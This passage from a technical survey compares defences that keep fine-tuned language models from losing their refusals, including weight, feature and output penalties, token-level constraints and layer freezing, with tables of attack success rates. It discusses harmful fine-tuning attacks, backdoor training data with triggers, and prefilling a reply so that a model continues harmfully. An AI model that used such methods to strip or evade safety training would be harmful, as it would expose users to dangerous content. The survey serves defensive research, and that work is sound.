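2. Train for $K_2$ steps on the user's data to minimise $h(w) + \frac{\rho}{2}\|w - \tilde w_{t+1}\|^2$. Call the result $w_{t+1}$.
3. Start the next cycle from $w_{t+1}$.

Unlike L2-SP, the penalty does not tie the model to its original weights, so over many cycles the model can move far from them if both turns move it in roughly the same direction.

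Suppose a model has one weight, the safety loss is lowest at 0, the user's loss is lowest at 4, both are equally steep, and each turn runs until its loss stops falling. Without a penalty, the weight jumps between 0 and 4 and ends at 4, because the user's turn comes last. With $\rho = 1$, it settles into moving between 1.33 and 2.67. With $\rho = 9$, it moves between 1.89 and 2.11, close to the midpoint that minimises the sum of the two losses. A strong enough penalty therefore turns the alternation into something like joint training on both datasets.

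The main experiments used a Llama-2-7B model that the researchers had aligned themselves. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples from the sentiment task SST2, with varying shares of harmful examples. The figures are attack success rates, except in the last column.

| Method | No harmful data | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 49.1% | 51.6% | 52.5% | 53.6% | 95.3% |
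| Plain mixing of safety data | 33.8% | 42.0% | 43.9% | 47.4% | 49.3% | 95.3% |
| Alternation without the penalty | 34.3% | 46.0% | 49.0% | 50.7% | 50.6% | 95.2% |
| Lisa | 34.9% | 36.6% | 40.2% | 42.6% | 43.6% | 94.8% |
| Penalty without safety data | 31.4% | 31.6% | 32.3% | 32.9% | 34.1% | 87.0% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 38.3% | 41.7% | 41.8% | 46.4% | 46.5% | 18.2% |

These rates look poor for a defence partly because the starting model was not very safe, with about 34% of its replies flagged after training on the safety data alone. Lisa prevented roughly two-thirds of the rise above that level at a harmful ratio of 10%. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, since alternation without it did worse than plain mixing.

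The row for the penalty without safety data is probably the closest thing here to a test of L2-SP on refusals. Without safety turns, Lisa always measures drift from the same point, and Huang and colleagues say that the penalty then keeps the weights near the initial model. This set-up gave the lowest attack success rates in the table but lowered accuracy on an easy task by eight points. On school mathematics, it scored 4.2%, no better than a model that had seen none of the user's data (4.3%), while ordinary fine-tuning scored 22.1%. In that case, the penalty preserved safety by preventing the model from learning. Elastic weight consolidation did even worse. Its accuracy on a two-way choice was far below guessing, so the model had presumably not learned to answer in the required format.

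Lisa lowered the attack success rate on mathematics from 52.3% to 36.8%, while accuracy fell from 22.1% to 17.9%. With Mistral-7B, the attack success rate fell from 46.9% to 36.7%, and accuracy rose from 24.3% to 28.0%. Lisa added about 8% to the time per training step and used 3 gigabytes more memory. The provider also needs safety data for every fine-tuning job.

Lisa's results vary greatly between studies. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on publicly released chat models and reported an attack success rate of only 14.8% at a harmful ratio of 10%, rising to 20.1% at 40%. Another 2026 comparison, which used Llama-3.1-8B, reported an average of 52.5% for Lisa at a ratio of 10%. The starting models and training set-ups differed, so a developer should compare methods only within the same study.

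### Anchoring the last internal state

That second comparison comes from *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026), which questions the whole approach of limiting change inside the model. It argues that a language model has so many weights that it can produce any given behaviour in many ways. If a penalty blocks one way of fitting harmful examples, training can usually find another that satisfies the penalty. Lu, Sha and colleagues call this redundancy, and tested it by training Llama-3.1-8B on harmful data under three kinds of restriction.

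The first restriction penalised distance from the original weights. Between steps 60 and 600, the distance hardly changed (0.90, then 0.88), but the attack success rate rose from 8% to 73%. By comparison, harmless training on a sentiment task without a penalty moved the weights by more than 2. The second restriction confined each layer's update to a single random direction in that layer's input. The attack success rate still exceeded 65% in all eight trials, although the eight updates were almost perpendicular to one another. The third restriction penalised change in internal features across all layers. The features moved less than they did in harmless training, and their distance from the original stayed about the same while the attack success rate rose from 12% to 59%.

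These tests show that a model can stay close to its starting point, in weights or in features, and still lose its refusals. Such penalties may still help, since a strong enough one holds the model at its starting point, as Lisa's penalty did in the mathematics runs. In practice, though, any limit loose enough for the user's task may also be loose enough for harmful learning. The comparison with harmless training suggests this, but Lu and colleagues did not penalise the harmless runs. With a penalty, those models might also have learned their task within a smaller distance.

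Their alternative is to constrain the last internal state before the output, which they call a bottleneck. A language model scores each possible next token $t$ by multiplying its final internal state $h$ by a fixed list of numbers for that token:

$$\text{score}(t) = h^\top w_t$$

Whatever happens in earlier layers affects the next token only through $h$. If $h$ stays the same for a harmful request, the model gives the same probabilities to the first token of its reply as it did before fine-tuning. The method, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), has two stages:

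1. Before fine-tuning, the provider runs a few harmful requests, the anchors, through the aligned model and saves the final state $h_{\text{ref}}(x')$ at the last token of each.
2. At every training step, the program runs the anchors through the current model and adds the average squared change in these states to the loss.

The full loss for $K$ anchors is

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{user}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|h_\theta(x'_k) - h_{\text{ref}}(x'_k)\big\|^2$$

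The main experiments used eight anchors, $\lambda = 50$ and a harmful ratio of 10%. The figures are averages over four tasks: sentiment, news topics, mathematics and general instructions.

| Method | Attack success rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 70.7% | 78.1 |
| Lisa | 52.5% | 73.5 |
| SBR | 5.7% | 78.2 |

A penalty on the output probabilities of the first few tokens came second, at 25.1%. On the sentiment task, SBR's rate stayed between 4.1% and 8.2% as the harmful ratio rose from 5% to 30%, and in similar tests it averaged 6.1% on Qwen2.5-7B and 7.3% on Gemma-1.1-7B. SBR also remained effective over 50 epochs of training, unlike the other defences the researchers ran for that long. With eight anchors, training took only about 7% longer.

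The best evidence for the bottleneck argument comes from moving the penalty to different layers. With the penalty at layer 2 of 32, the attack success rate was 76.8%. It fell gradually to 55.9% at layer 30, then dropped to 5.8% at layer 32. Leaving the last two layers unconstrained was apparently enough to undo the protection. Internal states usually grow larger in later layers, so if the strength $\lambda$ was the same throughout, the penalty would have been weaker in the early ones. This could partly explain the gradual fall, but hardly the sudden drop at the end.

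This seems to conflict with Mukhoti and colleagues' finding that matching only the last layer worked poorly, but the two methods have different purposes. A linear probe for traffic signs needs rich features that the fine-tuning task may never use, while a refusal needs only a particular output. Mukhoti and colleagues also computed their penalty on the fine-tuning data, whereas SBR computes its penalty on harmful requests.

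Redundancy could in principle defeat SBR too. SBR fixes the final state for only eight anchor requests, so training can still change it for every other request, and the penalty directly controls only the first token of each reply. SBR therefore protects against other harmful requests only if its effect spreads to them from the anchors. It did in the experiments, where a single anchor chosen at random cut the attack success rate on the sentiment task from 67.8% to about 6%.

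Lu and colleagues attribute this to how the aligned model represents requests. They measured the squared distance from one anchor to the final states of 100 unseen harmful requests and 100 sentiment prompts. It averaged about 2.5 for the harmful requests and 6.8 for the sentiment prompts. If the model represents harmful requests as one tight group, holding one member in place may hold its neighbours too. The comparison is rather easy, though, because all the sentiment prompts belong to one narrow task and could form their own group for that reason alone. Harmless requests that sound dangerous would be a better test, but the study included none, so it does not measure over-refusal. Because SBR preserves the aligned model's states, as DER preserves its logits, it will probably keep whatever over-refusal the model already has without adding much.

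The comparison with other defences also favours SBR somewhat, because Lisa and two of the others kept their authors' recommended settings, while Lu and colleagues tried several strengths of SBR on one of the tasks in the main results. The harmful training examples and test requests all came from BeaverTails, so it is still unclear how well a few anchors protect against other kinds of harmful request. SBR also depends on the original alignment, so it cannot make an unsafe model safe. Lu and colleagues say that it does not address jailbreaks used on a finished model.

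### Choosing the inputs for the penalty

The penalties differ in the inputs on which they compare the two models, and this may matter as much as the choice of layer.

| Method | What the penalty compares | Inputs for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| L2-SP | Weights | None |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Weights, scaled by sensitivity | Data from the original task, before training |
| Lisa | Weights | None, but by default a tenth of the training steps use safety data |
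| LDIFS | Features at several layers | The user's fine-tuning data |
| SBR | Final state before the output | Harmful requests |

A measure of functional change depends on the chosen inputs. Benjamin and colleagues define theirs as an average over a distribution of data. They found that a few hundred examples were enough to estimate it to within a few per cent, but the estimate applies only to inputs from that distribution. With LDIFS, matching features on harmless prompts may therefore not protect the model's behaviour on harmful ones.

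Some evidence suggests that penalising feature changes on the fine-tuning data alone might also preserve features on other inputs. When Mukhoti and colleagues applied LDIFS to satellite images alone, CLIP's features also stayed close to the original on everyday objects and traffic signs. They concluded that the fine-tuning data can be sufficient. But these are all ordinary images that CLIP processes in much the same way, and refusals may depend on features that customer-service dialogues hardly use.

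A simplified calculation, not taken from any of these studies, shows how the penalty could stay small despite such a change. Suppose an internal feature measures how dangerous a request sounds, with a value of 0.1 on customer-service prompts and 10 on harmful requests. The next layer multiplies it by a weight of 1, and training reduces this weight to 0.5. The result changes by 0.05 on customer-service prompts and by 5 on harmful requests, so the squared penalty is 0.0025 on the former and 25 on the latter. A penalty computed only on the user's data would therefore barely increase when training weakens the signal that leads to refusal.

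This worry may matter less when the training data is harmless. A feature that is almost zero on the training prompts also receives almost no gradient from them, so training barely changes how the model uses it. Matching features on harmless inputs may then be enough to limit the side effects. If the user's data contains harmful examples, the gradient along that feature is much larger. LDIFS would then compute part of its penalty on harmful requests too, but only in proportion to their share of the data, and the standard loss would oppose the penalty.

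Direct evidence from language models is scarce. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* applied LDIFS to the fine-tuning data at every fifth layer and found almost no effect on emergent misalignment, which is a different problem from lost refusals. The two penalties in this group that are computed on harmful requests and have been tested on refusals, SBR and Surgery, both did well. Surgery works on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine how much each token draws on the others. In many heads, one token, often the first, receives far more attention than the rest. Liu and colleagues measured the size of this effect in each head on harmful requests paired with either harmful answers or refusals, and penalised the heads where the effect was larger with harmful answers. The attack success rate was on average about 5.5 percentage points lower with Surgery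 than with Lisa, and task accuracy was similar.

These results suggest that harmful requests are the safer choice of input, but they do not isolate the effect, because SBR, Surgery and LDIFS differ in what they penalise as well as in their inputs. A clean test would apply the same feature penalty at the same layers and strength, once with harmless prompts and once with harmful ones, and compare refusals after fine-tuning. None of these studies included that test. A provider can still include harmful requests with little effort, because SBR needs only a handful and, unlike plain mixing, does not require anyone to write the refusals.

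## Penalising change in the model's outputs, above all the first words

Changes in weights and internal features affect users only through the model's output. A penalty can therefore compare outputs directly, as Dark Experience Replay does with the stored logits of a few refusals. KL divergence is more common and needs no stored examples, because it can compare the original and fine-tuned models on the user's own data.

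### The uniform KL penalty

For a response of $T$ tokens, the loss becomes

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{FT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,P_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The penalty is uniform because its strength $\lambda$ is the same at every position. Some versions put the reference model's distribution first. With LoRA, the extra pass computes the reference probabilities with the added matrices switched off.

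*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tested this penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ on Qwen2.5-7B, using four datasets of insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice. After training on the legal advice, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 25.3% of the time without the penalty and 2.2% with it. The average reduction over the four datasets was about 91%, and incoherent answers also became rare. But the model learned less from the training data too. Its rate of bad answers to legal questions was 8.7% with the penalty, compared with 22.7% without it. This is helpful when the data is bad, but the penalty limits learning from useful data as well, and it stopped the model from learning some unusual harmless tasks.

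The penalty comes from reinforcement learning, and Lambert traces it to dialogue agents that came well before today's language models. Reinforcement learning programs usually measure the divergence on text that the model has just generated, by averaging $\log P_\theta - \log P_{\theta_0}$ over the tokens. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from the dataset, so the penalty has the same weakness as LDIFS: it can stay small on harmless data while refusals weaken.

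A developer can avoid this by computing the penalty on other data. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) compared seven ways of using a limited amount of alignment data to prevent emergent misalignment and similar side effects. Simply mixing the alignment data into the training set was not enough. A KL penalty computed on that data did better than more sophisticated methods, although every gain in alignment still came with some loss of capability. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trains the model on written refusals for harmful prompts and applies the KL penalty only to harmless prompts, so the penalty protects helpful answers while the refusals change.

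### Damage at the start of the reply

A uniform penalty spreads its effect over the whole response, but the damage from fine-tuning is uneven. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. When they gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 experiments, it began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

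Starting a reply with a refusal can make a model much less likely to produce harmful content. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot". In ordinary text, those words rarely lead into compliance, so even a model trained only to predict text tends to continue them as a refusal. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones, so safety training had changed how the model starts a reply far more than how it continues one.

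*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of the learning takes place at the opening of a reply because, once a reply has begun as a refusal, the base model already gives the remaining words a high probability, so they add little to the training signal. The proof assumes that these later probabilities are close to 1. In the paper's measurements on two Llama models, typical values were only around 0.5, which makes the bound too loose to imply anything. The argument is plausible, but it does not establish how large the effect should be.

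Fine-tuning undoes the safety training at the same positions. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, with a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The aligned model gave the opening words of a harmful answer a very low probability, so these tokens had the highest loss and the largest gradients, and the model's output probabilities changed most at those positions.

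Harmless data can have a similar effect. Llama-2-7B-Chat often opens a helpful reply with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", whereas the answers in a dataset of summaries or database queries have no such opening. The opening tokens therefore have large gradients here too, and Qi and colleagues suggest that the resulting updates also disrupt refusal openings. The attack success rate was 13.6% after ten steps on database queries and only slightly higher, at 14.9%, after more than 600. On the SAMSum dialogue summaries, it was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% at the end. But when Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on Dolly, most of the loss of safety came later, so a developer should test a model throughout the run.

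### A separate constraint for each position

If most of the damage occurs in the opening, a strong constraint there might protect refusals and leave the rest of the reply free to change. Qi and colleagues designed a loss with a separate strength $\beta_t$ for each position $t$:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{P_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

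where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. The effect of this loss is easiest to see in its gradient. Let $\Delta_t$ be the aligned model's log-probability for the target token minus the current model's:

$$\Delta_t = \log P_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Because $-\log\sigma(-z) = \log(1+e^{z})$, the loss at position $t$ equals $\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log(1+e^{\beta_t\Delta_t})$. The derivative of $\log(1+e^z)$ is $\sigma(z)$, and the aligned model is frozen, so the chain rule gives

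$$\nabla \ell_t = -\,w_t\,\nabla \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad w_t = 2\,\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t)$$

Without $w_t$, this is the gradient of the standard loss. The method therefore trains on the same targets and only changes how strongly each token counts. If $r$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the aligned model, the weight simplifies to

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + r^{\beta_t}}$$

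Suppose the aligned model gives the first word of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, and training has raised it to 0.01. Then $r$ is 10. With $\beta_t = 2$, the weight is $2/(1+100)$, or about 0.02, so the token has almost stopped influencing training. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, the weight is $2/(1+1.26)$, or about 0.89, and training on the token continues nearly as usual. The table gives the weight for other changes in probability.

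| Current probability relative to the aligned model | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 1.11 | 1.52 | 1.98 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 100 times | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.0002 |

When a target token becomes less likely than it was under the aligned model, its weight rises towards 2, which pushes the token's probability back up. When the token becomes more likely, the weight falls but never reaches zero, so the constraint slows the change without setting a hard limit. If $\beta_t$ is very small, the loss is almost the same as the standard loss. If $\beta_t$ is very large, training hardly raises the target token's probability beyond its level before fine-tuning.

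Qi and colleagues also derive this loss from a reinforcement-learning objective in which $\beta_t$ is the strength of a KL penalty at position $t$. The loss is simpler than a full KL penalty because it uses only the probability of the target token. A provider could calculate the reference model's probabilities for these tokens once, before training, and store one number per token.

### Results of the position-based constraint

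In the main experiments, $\beta_t$ was 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.1 for later tokens. The learning rate rose gradually over the first ten steps. This warm-up matters because every weight is 1 at the start, so the first steps are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning and could remove refusals before the constraint takes effect.

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, whose attack success rates before fine-tuning were below 2%. Training on the backdoor data makes a model answer harmful requests only when they contain a trigger, and the test requests contained the trigger. For the three harmless tasks, the second number is the task score.

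| Fine-tuning data | Llama-2: standard | Llama-2: constrained | Gemma: standard | Gemma: constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Identity-changing examples | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Backdoor data | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
| SAMSum summaries | 23.4% / 51.7 | 3.2% / 50.1 | 2.0% / 51.5 | 2.4% / 51.9 |
| Database queries | 15.4% / 99.1 | 3.2% / 98.5 | 2.8% / 99.2 | 2.4% / 98.6 |
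| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% / 41.7 | 2.0% / 37.4 | 2.9% / 63.3 | 1.7% / 63.6 |

The constraint prevented most of the damage to both models from fine-tuning on harmful data. After 25 passes over only harmful answers, Llama-2 answered fewer than one in twenty harmful requests, even though the loss used no safety examples.

The results on harmless data are less impressive than they look. Gemma had almost no loss of safety to prevent. Llama-2 did lose safety, but the standard runs in the table had no warm-up. With the same ten-step warm-up, standard training gave Llama-2 attack success rates of 3.8% on summaries, 3.3% on database queries and 2.9% on mathematics, where accuracy stayed at 41.6%. Warm-up alone was therefore about as safe as the constraint, without the constraint's four-point loss in mathematics. A developer confident that the data is clean should try warm-up first.

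On harmful data, the method needed both the warm-up and the constraint. After training on the 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 89.4% with warm-up alone, 29.1% with the constraint alone and 4.6% with both. For the identity-changing examples, the corresponding rates were 44.8%, 69.6% and 8.1%.

Varying the strength by position also helped. When Qi and colleagues used the weak value of 0.1 for every token, fine-tuning on the harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 86.2%. Using the strong value of 2 for every token kept the rate at 0.5% but reduced mathematics accuracy to 2.1%, below the 25.5% the model had scored before fine-tuning. A value of 0.5 for every token came closest to the position-based settings, with an attack success rate of 7.2% and mathematics accuracy of 34.8%.

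### Penalising changes in safety-related words

Refusals also depend on a fairly small vocabulary. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) developed PACT (Preserving safety Alignment via Constrained Tokens), a penalty that concentrates on these words throughout the response. They began with a uniform KL penalty and tested it on data with harmful examples. When the penalty was weak, the model lost confidence in the words it uses to refuse, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this also restricted every other word, and the model could not learn the task.

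To find the safety tokens, PACT compares an aligned model with its base version. The aligned model first answers a set of harmful questions. At each position of each answer, the program calculates how much more probability the aligned model gives to every token $v$ in the vocabulary than the base model does. The average of these differences is the token's safety score, $d(v)$:

$$d(v) = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[P_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) - P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

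PACT keeps the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant", along with a comma.

As a check, the researchers changed the scores of these 50 tokens while a model was generating replies. Raising the scores lowered the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while doing the same for 50 random tokens gave a rate of 35.0%. Blocking the safety tokens increased the rate only to 41.5%, so the model could still refuse many requests using other words. All the prompts were harmful, so the test does not show whether raising the scores would also make the model refuse harmless requests.

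During fine-tuning, PACT compares the two models' probabilities over the safety tokens $S$ only. It multiplies the reference probabilities by the safety scores and rescales them to sum to 1:

$$q_{\text{ref}}(v) = \frac{P_{\text{ref}}(v)\,d(v)}{\sum_{u\in S} P_{\text{ref}}(u)\,d(u)}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{v\in S} q_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\log\frac{q_{\text{ref}}(v)}{q_\theta(v)}$$

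where $q_\theta$ is the current model's distribution over the same tokens, without the scores. This means that PACT does more than hold the model in place. Suppose the reference model gives "I" and "Such" equal probability, but "I" has three times the safety score. The penalty then pulls the model towards a ratio of 75 to 25, even though the aligned model split them evenly. If the program also rescales $q_\theta$ to sum to 1, there is a gap as well. Training could then make every safety token less likely by the same proportion without increasing the penalty.

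The reference model's own probabilities become less reliable on harmful training examples, because it has to predict the next word of an answer that has already begun to comply. PACT therefore runs the reference model a second time without the user's prompt, showing it only the answer so far. It then blends the two sets of logits $z$:

$$z_{\text{mix}} = (1-c_t)\,z_{\text{full}} + c_t\,z_{\text{no prompt}}, \qquad c_t = \sigma\big(I_\theta(t) - I_{\text{no prompt}}(t)\big)$$

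Here $I$ is the share of the safety tokens needed to cover 90% of their combined probability. A high value means the model spreads its probability over many safety tokens instead of favouring one clear refusal. When $I$ is higher for the current model than for the version without the prompt, the blend moves towards that version. But because $I$ lies between 0 and 1, $c_t$ stays between about 0.27 and 0.73, so PACT blends in a good deal of the version without the prompt even on harmless examples. The blending is strongest at the start of the response and fades later.

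Wang, Shi and colleagues used mixtures of 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones to compare PACT with Qi and colleagues' constraint. The table shows the attack success rate on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, followed by task accuracy.

| Model and task | Standard | Position-based constraint | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 94.5% / 81.7 | 80.0% / 56.0 | 29.5% / 80.9 |
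| Qwen2.5-7B, sentiment | 95.0% / 95.9 | 45.5% / 92.3 | 20.5% / 92.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 95.0% / 89.9 | 45.5% / 89.3 | 13.5% / 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 87.0% / 75.6 | 78.5% / 77.6 | 0.0% / 75.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, mathematics | 77.0% / 46.4 | 34.5% / 43.7 | 4.0% / 44.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, mathematics | 86.0% / 75.7 | 42.5% / 78.6 | 14.5% / 79.8 |

PACT was much safer than the position-based constraint in every row, usually with similar accuracy. On Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the rate below the 9.5% measured before fine-tuning, perhaps because the safety scores move the model beyond its original behaviour.

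The position-based constraint did far worse here than in Qi and colleagues' own tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, it left mathematics accuracy where it was before fine-tuning and still allowed an 80.0% attack success rate. Part of the difference comes from the choice of test, since the same model's rate was only 10.9% on another set of harmful requests, StrongREJECT. The training settings may matter too, since Qi and colleagues used batches of 64 and a warm-up, while PACT's experiments used batches of two. If the retest omitted the warm-up, the older method was at a serious disadvantage. In Lu and colleagues' comparison, a penalty on the first few tokens gave an intermediate figure of 25.1%.

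The name PACT suggests that the choice of tokens explains its success, but the researchers' step-by-step test gives more credit to the blending. On the news task, with accuracy close to 89% throughout, the HarmBench rate changed as follows:

| Version of the penalty | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| KL penalty on the full vocabulary | 73.0% |
| Safety tokens only | 69.0% |
| With safety scores | 51.5% |
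| With the no-prompt reference | 10.5% |
| With fading at later positions | 13.5% |

Limiting the penalty to safety tokens reduced the rate by only four points, while adding the no-prompt reference reduced it by 41 points. Adding that reference might also improve an ordinary KL penalty, but the study did not test this.

In the one test on harmless data, standard training did little damage to safety, so PACT could add little protection. After training on clean news data, the StrongREJECT rate was 1.3% with standard training and 1.0% with PACT, and PACT's accuracy was 2.3 points lower.

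### A penalty on two or three words

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, use a much simpler method, Safety Token Regularization (STR). They read the standard refusals of aligned models and picked three common words: "I", "cannot" and "can't". The program converts the chosen words into tokens and, at every position, penalises changes in their logits:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{FT}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(z_{t,k}^{\theta} - z_{t,k}^{\theta_0}\big)^2$$

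Here $K$ is the number of chosen tokens. The method requires no base model or safety examples.

The table gives the share of replies that a safety classifier judged harmful. For Alpaca, it shows the runs with a LoRA rank of 32. The harmful data is 100 examples from the 2023 experiments.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | STR with "I" | STR with "cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 0.0% | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
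| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 1.4% | 14.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, harmful data | 0.0% | 62.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, harmful data | 12.7% | 47.3% | 13.5% | 7.7% |

Constraining both words on Llama-3-8B lowered the rate on harmful data to 4.0%. In a separate comparison on Alpaca, the loss on held-out examples rose only from 0.79 to 0.80 or 0.81, so the model still learned the harmless data. A training step took 34% longer with STR than with ordinary LoRA (581 milliseconds versus 435).

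This works surprisingly well, given that the penalty does not hold the probability of a refusal constant. Suppose that after a harmful request "I" has a logit of 18 and "Sure" has 10. If training raises "Sure" to 20 and leaves "I" at 18, the model becomes more likely to open with "Sure" than with "I", but the penalty on "I" stays at zero. The model could in principle learn to comply this way. In these runs it apparently did not, perhaps because the same weights affect all the logits, which makes it hard to change the logit of one word alone.

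STR also made the model safer when it used randomly chosen tokens. Bach and Tran are uncertain why, but suggest that preserving any information about the original outputs may help. If so, STR works partly by limiting change in the outputs generally, like a weak version of DER applied to the user's data instead of stored refusals. PACT's experiment with random tokens does not contradict this, because the experiment raised those tokens' scores during generation and involved no training.

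A general restraint on training would also explain STR's effect on task performance. On a set of reasoning tasks, ordinary LoRA scored 66.8% on average at rank 16, but only 50.8% at rank 32 and 54.8% at rank 64. STR scored 67.8%, 67.5% and 70.8% at the same ranks. Ordinary LoRA's drop at the higher ranks suggests that the training settings were too aggressive there, so gentler settings might have helped as well.

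STR has two practical limits. Bach and Tran used a stronger penalty for high-risk data than for harmless data, which is difficult for a provider that cannot tell the two apart. STR also ties the model to its original safety behaviour, as DER does.

### Harm later in the answer

Protecting the opening works only if a reply that starts safely stays safe. In tests by Lyu, Cai and colleagues, a short harmful passage could turn a reply harmful even after a long refusal, because the model tends to continue whatever text comes last. They conclude that extending protection from the first few tokens to a longer opening would not be enough.

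Harmful content in the training data can also appear later in an answer. Bad medical advice may begin with a sensible sentence and end with a dangerous dose, and insecure code may look ordinary until one faulty line. Qi and colleagues' settings leave training close to normal after the fifth token, so their constraint would do little to stop a model from learning such content. PACT and STR apply at every position, but they protect refusal words, which matter little in an answer that was never going to be a refusal. None of the three studies tested emergent misalignment, but a uniform KL penalty, which restricts the whole answer, did reduce it.

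Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, looked for the harmful training signal token by token. They compared a fine-tuned model with the safe original and with a copy trained on harmful data. The largest shifts towards the harmful copy came in the first few tokens, as Qi and colleagues had found, but some tokens in the middle and near the end also shifted strongly. Leaving the first five tokens of every response out of the loss made the model safer than standard training did, but worse at the task, because the openings of harmless answers contain useful information.

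Their own method, TOSS, can leave out tokens at any position. It trains one model on harmful data and another on good examples of the task, then scores each token in the user's data by the difference between their losses:

$$S(y_t) = \ell_{\text{task}}(y_t) - \ell_{\text{harmful}}(y_t)$$

A token with a loss of 3.0 under the task model and 0.5 under the harmful model scores 2.5, which marks it as typical of harmful text and unusual for the task. TOSS leaves the highest-scoring tokens out of the loss and trains on the rest. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) works on longer segments. A model built to detect unsafe text, called a guardrail model, rates each response as it unfolds, and training then reinforces the safe segments and suppresses the unsafe ones. Unlike the position-based constraint, both methods need a second model to recognise harm.

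Another option is to teach the model to recover from a bad start before anyone fine-tunes it. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. When they then gave the model the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. Recovery training gave only partial protection against harmful fine-tuning. After standard fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 55.2%, compared with 88.9% for the original model without recovery training. When fine-tuning used the position-based constraint and warm-up, the rate was 5.2%, no better than the 4.6% without recovery training.

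A model may also retain some ability to refuse partway through an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn could make a model refuse even after it had begun a harmful reply. The signal of harmful content was much clearer at this marker than at the preceding words. A provider hosting the model could use this as a check during generation, in addition to any constraint during training.

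Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so it is unclear which first words a constraint should protect. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that these models' refusals can collapse at the very start of the reasoning. Its remedy, which inserts a learned safety signal at that point in deployment, was less effective against some stronger attacks. A developer who fine-tunes such a model with a position-based constraint should therefore constrain the start of the reasoning most strongly, and possibly the start of the answer too. Qi and colleagues tested older chat models that answer directly, so their experiments do not show whether five tokens would be enough in either place.

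## Freezing weights and restricting the direction of updates

A penalty discourages certain changes, but training can still make them if they lower the task loss enough. A developer can instead rule some changes out by freezing part of the model or removing part of each update. These methods usually assume that a model's safety depends on particular layers, weights or directions of change, and that the model can learn a new task without disturbing them. If safety and ordinary ability depend on the same parts, protecting safety will also limit the model's ability.

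### Freezing layers and individual weights

A frozen weight keeps its value throughout training. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, proposed freezing a block of consecutive layers in the middle of the model, a method they call Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning (SPPFT). They locate these "safety layers" in two stages:

1. They run pairs of prompts through the aligned model and compare the internal states at the final token, layer by layer, using cosine similarity. Two harmless prompts stay similar throughout. When one prompt is harmless and the other harmful, a gap opens in the middle layers, so this is roughly where the model begins to tell them apart.
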